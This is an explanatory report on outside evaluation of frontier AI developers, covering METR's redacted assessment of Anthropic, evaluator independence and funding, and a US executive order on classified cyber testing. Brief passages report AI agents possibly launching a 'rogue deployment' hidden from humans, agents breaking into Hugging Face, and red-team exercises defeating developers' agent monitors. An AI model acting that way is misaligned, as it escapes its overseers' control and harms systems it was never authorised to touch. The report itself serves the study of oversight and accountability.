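METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

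ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the extent of the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give rivals "a roadmap" and worsen the risk that worried METR. He also called the information commercially sensitive.

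The safety argument for the redactions has some force. If Anthropic has found a way of using AI that doubles the pace of research, publishing it could lead several other companies to adopt it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and a reader cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

The public can examine only some of the case, including the index and how the estimate changes under different assumptions. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI was the main cause, and Mowshowitz reports that it also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers must therefore trust Anthropic to have supplied accurate data and METR to have interpreted it well. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public had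 to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

How much a redaction hinders the reader depends on what it removes. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Sato listed METR's redactions in a post on the forum LessWrong. They included details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. None of the redacted material had affected METR's conclusions, so a reader could still follow the argument from the published evidence. In the Anthropic assessment, a reader who doubts the 80% cannot follow the argument far enough to say where it goes wrong.

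The missing evidence could be shown to selected readers without being published. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena METR's full report. Either approach would give a public authority a second opinion on the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors, if the authority had staff able to interpret it and could keep it secret.

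### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

METR estimated the acceleration, but Anthropic determined whether it met the company's threshold for automated research, which is a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra explains that under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic can count a doubling it observes or one it expects, measured against the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.

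In early November, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, Anthropic said that this model had not met the threshold. The next day, in an amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on expected future models.

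The last two statements can both be true because the threshold covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. One is about a finished model, and the other is about where the company's research is heading. A regulator whose rule applied only to released models would have heard on November 9 that the threshold had not been met, while one whose rule covered expected progress would have heard a day later that it had.

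METR's estimate alone could not show whether Anthropic had met the threshold either. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was higher than METR's average, a doubling by METR's measure would be less than a doubling by Anthropic's. But Anthropic only needs to expect a doubling, so it could meet the threshold before anyone measured one.

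An expectation is also harder for outsiders to check than a test result. They can test Mythos 5.2 themselves, but to judge a claim about future models they need the forecasts, the scores of models still in development and the reasons to think the trend will continue. METR had seen such evidence. Someone with only the public documents could see that Anthropic had changed its position within days, but not whether new evidence, METR's report or the legal risk of misleading investors had prompted the change.

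### What four companies had agreed to earlier

The Anthropic assessment covered one company and one subject. METR had already carried out a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it very hard to stop.

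| | Frontier Risk Report | Assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Period | February 16 to March 16, 2026 | August 12 to October 29, 2026 |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Access to models | METR tested the most capable internal models and could read their raw reasoning | METR saw scores and records but did not run the unreleased models |
| The company's control over publication | Could redact or anonymise its non-public information but not veto the report | Could redact any non-public information |
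| Effect of redactions | None important to the conclusions, except where METR noted it | Most of the evidence METR found most informative is missing |

The earlier report gives readers more of the evidence behind its conclusions, but its terms let a company withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote that a company could have done so for any reason.

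If companies can withdraw from an assessment without readers knowing, the published results can make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join an assessment, three of them have serious problems, and two of those three leave when they learn what the evaluator has found. The published report would show problems at one company in eight instead of three in ten, and readers would not know that two companies were missing. If the evaluator had to name every company that joined, the two could still leave, but readers would know they had left and could ask why.

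METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected the report. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Omitting such claims is ordinary editorial caution, but the lack of comparisons is a loss for a regulator, which may need to know whose agents are the most dangerous or whose monitoring is the weakest. METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose in future.

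### From access to evidence

Developers have since promised outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", separately from the assessment described above. Anthropic was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Three weeks earlier, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) had raised the question of how to make sure such arrangements produce useful results.

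Outside evaluators can verify little from a developer's records if the developer chooses which ones they read. Suppose a developer claims that its agents rarely misbehave, and an evaluator reads 60 transcripts and finds no misbehaviour. If the evaluator drew them at random from all the agents' work, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of transcripts contain misbehaviour it would recognise (0.95^60 ≈ 0.05). If the developer picked the 60, the evaluator learns almost nothing about the rest.

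Some claims also need an active test. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises in which evaluators spent three weeks trying to defeat a developer's systems for monitoring its own agents. The study at Anthropic was published in March and the one at OpenAI in October. The evaluators found new vulnerabilities in both, which the monitors' logs alone might not have revealed.

Partial access can mislead too. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks at Anthropic several times as it received more detailed data. If the company had stopped supplying data halfway through, METR might have published a different answer in good faith. An evaluator can reduce this risk by listing beforehand the evidence it would need for each conclusion, and then reporting what it never received.

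A correct finding can become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer apply. Anthropic's estimate of its acceleration was 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card, and METR's was 1.9 after it added a few newer models. A regulator using such a figure near a threshold of two would need a new estimate each time the company finished training a model, including models it never releases.

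## Who chooses and pays the outside evaluators?

If a regulator needs a new estimate for every model, it needs evaluators who can return each time, and developers currently decide whether they can. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its report, even if the developer doesn't pay it.

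### How an unpaid evaluator can depend on a developer

Donations fund METR, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. But companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for a model's use. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that these benefits give it a reason to keep up "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Even if donors paid for the tokens, METR would still depend on the companies for access to unreleased models.

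METR and Redwood Research acknowledged this kind of pressure after they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The researchers edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and said that the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that some of their decisions reflected the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. That concern is partly public-spirited, because a developer that regretted the invitation might let nobody investigate the next incident, but readers can't tell how much milder it made the report.

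Developers have some power even over people who test public models. In March 2024, more than 200 researchers signed a letter saying that auditors feared losing their accounts or facing legal action if they tested a model without permission. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reports that the researchers asked for a "safe harbor" for responsible testing.

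Contracts can also limit what evaluators publish. Reuters saw one that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies often impose such terms on the firms they work with, but in a safety evaluation the confidential information may be evidence that the model is dangerous.

A contract can give outside researchers more freedom. In spring 2026, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR study data on about 250,000 conversations with Claude (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, accuracy, its own confidential information and anything that would help people misuse the model. The agreements explicitly allowed the researchers to publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. However, the researchers saw only aggregated results, so they could not read a conversation to check whether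 Claude had classified it correctly.

Evaluators can have personal interests too. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that some people with the right skills come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares until some time has passed. If an evaluator still held $2 million of a developer's shares (an invented figure), a report that cut the share price by 5% would cost that person $100,000. Evaluators may also hope to work for a company they are assessing.

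Commercial evaluators may also sell other products to the developers whose models they evaluate. Scale AI, for example, also supplies training data. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) warns that such private evaluators could produce biased results even when acting in good faith.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. But those supervisors work for a public authority, and the bank can't replace them with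 others it prefers.

Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly but wants the money to come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. The deal is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects developers to use several evaluators at once and that Accenture will work for other developers too.

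Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest. Accenture has many other clients, so losing its evaluation contract would probably hurt it less than it would hurt a small specialist. But a harsh report could put its other business with Anthropic at risk, a problem METR doesn't have.

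METR's team started under different terms, which Anthropic announced on October 15. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

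| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR is at the third level. Anthropic cannot veto its findings on risks, incidents or company practices, and can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR had a weaker right to publish in its separate study of Anthropic's research speed, where the company could remove any non-public information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. This rule protects trade secrets, but it also prevents those colleagues from checking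 the team's reasoning.

SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates models' biological capabilities, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. So if SecureBio's findings are unfavourable, it will be asking Anthropic for better terms just after criticising it.

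In September, Anthropic promised embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, but by mid-October only METR was reported to have it. The company said its other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models operate. New evaluators probably make more mistakes, but Anthropic could correct these by commenting on drafts, without having the right to block publication.

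Anthropic selects the evaluators and sets their level. It is less clear who can dismiss them. Reuters' account of METR's terms doesn't mention a minimum period or any limit on Anthropic's reasons for ending the arrangement. The ban on vetoes protects a report METR has already written, but METR couldn't write the next one if it lost access.

#### The argument over editorial control

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as October 5. By October 8, Anthropic had apparently softened its position in talks with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential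 information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work. This could make staff less willing to speak openly, and the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with employees. Another measure was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would leave them fairly free within the company.

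### What six companies promised at the White House

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord says companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control: internal controls that monitor capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks these controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports.

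The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the text says that it may make sense to turn the measures into law later. The accord also does not set the terms of the outside reviews, including how the evaluators should carry them out.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the promise that outside auditors will assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This is narrower than checking whether the company has measured its model correctly or set its threshold in the right place. If a company intends its monitor to catch only the most obvious misbehaviour, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitor works as intended.

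In early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to aim for the board committee to meet by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company would therefore still hire its own auditor. The board committee could make the auditor less dependent on the executives whose work the auditor checks, but the directors also have a duty to the company.

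### Complaints from evaluators and from officials

Evaluators complain mostly about their weak bargaining position. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before its release, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment but ended up getting only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that companies "can almost dictate terms", and called for laws that require outside evaluations and specify their extent.

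Because a rushed test tends to understate ability, a developer can gain from a short deadline without influencing a word of the report.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people at the White House and in AI companies think existing evaluators are too close to the leading developers. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long supported work on AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

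METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The lack of funding doesn't address Sacks's objection, which concerned personal connections. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked for developers are well suited to evaluate models. This explains why personal connections are hard to avoid, but doesn't show that they are harmless.

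Having friends and former colleagues at a developer might make an evaluator too lenient, while a prior belief that AI is very dangerous might make it too harsh. METR has published judgements in both directions. It found that Anthropic had understated its acceleration, but it also agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. A reader who suspects either bias would learn more if a second evaluator with different connections examined the same evidence.

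That evaluator would need to be competent as well as unconnected. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. These developers would have the skill, but they would also have a commercial interest in finding fault with their rivals' models and learning their secrets. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations.

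More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on September 18 that proposed minimum conditions for outside evaluators. Under these conditions, an AI company could not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. METR appears to meet them, but Accenture may not, depending on how much its other work for Anthropic is worth.

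### What financial auditing shows about who pays

Companies have long paid the auditors who check their accounts. Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. They add that empirical studies of financial auditing have found that such incentives systematically bias results in management's favour.

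Enron shows how badly an audit can fail, but a single case can't show how often auditors give in to their clients. It is also more relevant to evaluators that have other business with the developer to protect, as Andersen did with Enron and Accenture does with Anthropic. Banning evaluators from selling other services to the developers they assess would address that problem, but the developer would still pay for the evaluation.

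Financial auditors also have an advantage over AI evaluators because the law requires large listed companies to have their accounts audited. A company that dismisses a strict auditor must find another, while a developer that ends a voluntary evaluation does not have to arrange a new one.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

Koivula and Tlaie base their remedy on TÜV, the German inspection bodies whose work now ranges from vehicles to medical devices. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers. The association also insured the boilers, so a careless inspection could cost it money, whereas an AI evaluator usually loses no money when it misses a danger.

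Under their plan, each leading AI company would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators, and pay them. The plan also includes rules on who qualifies, a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

With capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million under the 0.05% levy. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to the average audit fees of large American companies. Anthropic now expects to spend much more than this with Accenture, an average of at least $200 million a year. The levy would raise that much only from a company with $400 billion of capital spending. The Accenture money is for building capacity as well as for evaluations, but a fund that had to support embedded teams at every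 developer would probably need a higher rate.

A pooled fund makes evaluators less dependent on any one company. If six companies contribute equally and one leaves, the fund loses a sixth of its income, whereas an evaluator with a single client would lose all of its income if that client left. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, to start the fund, and a voluntary fund can't stop several companies from leaving together. The fund also wouldn't give evaluators access to models. METR already works without fees from developers but still needs their permission to see an unreleased model.

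Limits on repeat contracts address a different pressure, the evaluator's wish to be rehired. Suppose an evaluator earns $4 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by 25 percentage points, the report costs the evaluator $5 million on average (0.25 × $20 million). If a rule ends the contract after this year, there is no renewal to lose. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating evaluators in this way, and listed companies in the United Kingdom already have to rotate their auditors. But a new evaluator has to learn how the company works, and there may not be enough qualified evaluators for frequent rotation.

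Accreditation, in which a recognised body certifies evaluators against a common standard, would exclude incompetent evaluators and could require the rest to disclose conflicts of interest. It would not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one. Suppose there are ten accredited evaluators, all honest, and only two would judge a borderline model to be below a threshold. A developer that knows their past reports can hire one of those two. If a regulator assigned an evaluator at random, the chance of getting either of the two would be 20%. Random assignment therefore removes the bias from the developer's choice, which would remain even if no evaluator cared about money.

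AI evaluation could also follow the example of Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that AI companies give their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them on different companies' models and share the results without revealing the questions. The results would be easier to compare, and developers would no longer run the tests themselves, though they would still design them.

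All of these remedies work better if developers can't withhold access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. If a law required every leading developer to admit them, evaluators could publish harsh reports with less fear of losing their place. The law would also have to specify who selects the evaluators, or developers could comply by admitting only the ones they like.

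With public funding, evaluators would no longer rely on developers' money, but they would depend on the government instead. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals may prefer lenient findings, and officials who distrust effective altruism could exclude METR for its connections to the movement rather than for errors in its work. A budget fixed for several years and published criteria for choosing evaluators would make it harder for officials to press for lenient findings or exclude evaluators for their connections.

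## Can governments measure capabilities themselves?

A government can test models itself instead of paying evaluators. If it did this well enough, it would need developers' measurements much less. The United States is trying this for cyber capabilities. Its agencies can run tests that no company could run alone, but they still rely on developers to hand over their models and, in most cases, to notice that a model needs testing.

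### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The order gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA is an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, and CISA helps protect civilian government networks. The process includes a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model".

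| Task | Who does it under the order |
|---|---|
| Designing the test | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in consultation with White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Running the test | No named agency |
| Setting the threshold | The same three bodies, with the final decision apparently the NSA director's |
| Making the determination | The NSA director, on the usual reading |

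The wording on the last two tasks is ambiguous. The agencies must "determine the threshold", and the next sentence leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director. Taken literally, this means the director decides where the threshold lies. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) reads it as saying that the director decides whether a given model crosses the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes the director does both.

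Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out any mandatory licence or permit. A developer first asks the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

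The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as the period before public release, which comes later. If the 30 days had been tied to public release, the government might never have got access to a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations without planning a general release. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, just over the 20 that the AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer may offer less.

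The developer's own tests still matter because the developer has to contact the government first. The threshold is classified, and the agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A developer that doesn't know the threshold has to guess from its own test results whether to make contact. If its elicitation is weak, it may honestly see no reason to do so.

Developers also helped shape the terms of access. The order tells the agencies to design the voluntary framework with them, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites a Politico report that the three companies asked to continue A/B testing (comparing versions of a product) during development without government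 interference. The White House agreed. If a developer runs such a test on the public, some people could use a version of a model before the government finishes reviewing it. Nobody has reported that the companies influenced the classified threshold.

### What has happened since the August deadline

On August 3, a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been ready by the August 1 deadline, but did not say whether the benchmark and threshold were ready too. White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people familiar with the plans expected the framework to resemble the evaluations that the government was already running.

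Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review before releasing it in September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The review could have shown how a government's measurement compares with a developer's, since OpenAI had already given Astra its highest cyber rating. But neither the government nor the company has to publish the result, or even disclose that a review took place, so the public doesn't know whether the NSA considers Astra a covered frontier model.

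The framework was also supposed to make the government more predictable. In June, before the framework existed, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, a source told Axios. The officials were informally using Anthropic's model as the standard. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had complained about inconsistent reviews and hoped the framework would make them consistent. Outsiders can't tell whether it has, because they don't know which models the government has reviewed or what standard it applied.

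### Should one agency set the standard and apply it?

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. For example, if testers gave a model one hour for each attack when it needed three, the agency would wrongly find that the model is not covered.

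Other agencies also combine testing with setting standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars and sets national safety standards, as the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points out. But it publishes its crash data, so carmakers and independent engineers can dispute its conclusions. Combining the two tasks is riskier at the NSA because the agency works in secret.

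The concern is greater because the NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which has been in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of the company's models. The NSA might have a sound technical reason for designating an Anthropic model and not a similar one from a competitor, but if it had none, Anthropic would find that hard to show.

A mistaken designation does a developer little immediate harm, because the order only invites the developer to provide access. The harm could grow if the government made participation a condition of contracts or research funding, which Campus Technology considers possible. Failing to designate a dangerous model could be worse for the public, because the model could reach trusted partners and then the public without any government review.

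The Federation proposes adding an assessor between AI developers and the federal agencies, which would still make the final decision. The Department of Defense would choose the assessor from the federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's National Security Engineering Center. These are outside organisations that do research for the government under long-term agreements. The agreements restrict their work for other clients, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Several already have secure facilities and experience in both AI and cybersecurity.

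This would solve some of the problems with private evaluators, because a developer could not choose a lenient centre or threaten to stop paying it. But the centres depend on the government, particularly the department that includes the NSA. A centre that wanted to keep its contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA that its test was badly designed, just as evaluators may hesitate to offend developers that control their access. It would help if a different department chose the assessor, or if the assessor also reported to Congress.

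Using an assessor would also take time. The Federation considers the cost manageable because the centres already work for the department. But if the second check had to fit into the same 30 days, each team would have less time to work out how best to elicit the model's abilities. The centres could save time by reviewing the benchmark once, before they receive any model, and then repeating only the tests whose results are close to the threshold.

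### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Officials have good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Campus Technology says hostile groups could use a detailed offensive benchmark to evaluate and improve their own systems. Secrecy also makes the results more reliable. A classified task probably wasn't in a model's training data, unlike the public flaws in ExploitBench, and developers can't train a model to do well or badly on tasks they don't know.

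These reasons don't apply equally to everything the government is withholding. Axios noted that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the voluntary framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality and early access. An attacker would gain little from knowing how a developer can challenge a decision. The White House official answered that the government doesn't have to circulate a document just because it is unclassified.

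On August 3, five Democratic senators asked who would decide whether a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. In September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished and that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had also asked for its release.

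The order gives outsiders few ways to check the process. Hickok points out that it does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Academic researchers and smaller companies can't find out whether the agencies apply the threshold consistently. Even a customer who learned that a model had passed would not know what the test was or how close the model came to the threshold, so if the threshold were 50 tasks out of 100, the model might have solved 10 or 49.

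Secrecy could also hide flaws in a government test for years. METR found the problems with Anthropic's staff survey because it could read the questions. More people with security clearance, in Congress or at the research centres the Federation names, could check the government's test without publishing any of its tasks. The government could also publish how many models it had reviewed, how long it had spent on each and how many it had designated.

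### The American and British institutes

The United States and the United Kingdom also have specialist institutes that test models. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order names NIST, its parent body, but not the institute itself. The institute still has a role in the testing framework, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

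| | United States (CAISSI) | United Kingdom (AI Security Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million a year | About eight times as much |
| Access agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026 | Companies include OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Testing | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models | Has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023 |
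| Publication | Has stopped publishing its research | Published combined results from two years of testing |

The American budget is at most a twentieth of what Anthropic expects to invest per year, on average, in its evaluation work with Accenture. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing funds and leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark.

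CAISSI also lacks stable leadership. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

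The centre had stopped publishing before that move. Hickok reports that within days of the June order, news emerged that the administration had asked the centre to stop issuing public reports on models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) mentions an earlier report, in which the centre evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Other researchers could compare such a report with their own tests. If the centre now finds that an American developer has understated a model's abilities, the public may never find out.

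A regulator could use the industry-wide trends in the British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* to decide when to revisit a threshold, but it would still need a test of each new model to decide whether that model meets the threshold.

Both institutes also test safeguards. OpenAI reports that in joint exercises, government testers tried to get past its protections against biological misuse and looked for security problems in its products, and that this work led to security improvements. Such exercises show how easily someone can misuse a protected product, but testers need a version without the protections to measure what the underlying model can do.

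### Where governments know more than developers

Governments can test models against things that companies are not allowed to see. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and US intelligence agencies used a Mythos model to look for weaknesses in highly sensitive government computer systems. An official said the model found some within hours (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Anthropic could not have run this test alone, and a simulated corporate network would have been a poor substitute for the real systems.

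Accounts of the result differ. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The official said that finding a weakness within hours did not mean the model could exploit it in that time. The difference is crucial for a cyber threshold, but outsiders can't check which account is right because the systems are classified.

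CAISI's agreements allow similar work on other models. According to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, they support testing in classified environments and let specialists from several agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. These specialists can help choose tasks that reflect what hostile groups are trying to do. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton told Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, that the centre adds "technical, scientific and national security expertise" to the company's own testing.

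### Where governments still depend on developers

Most basically, governments depend on developers for access to their models. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA got full access only in about the second week of June. Trump had told CISA to help build the benchmark about a week earlier, and selected companies had been using the model since April. So when work on the benchmark began, one of the three bodies responsible lacked full access to the model that had prompted it.

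Governments can also cut off their own testers. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 that month after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). To keep access stable, a government therefore has to coordinate its own agencies as well as reach agreements with developers.

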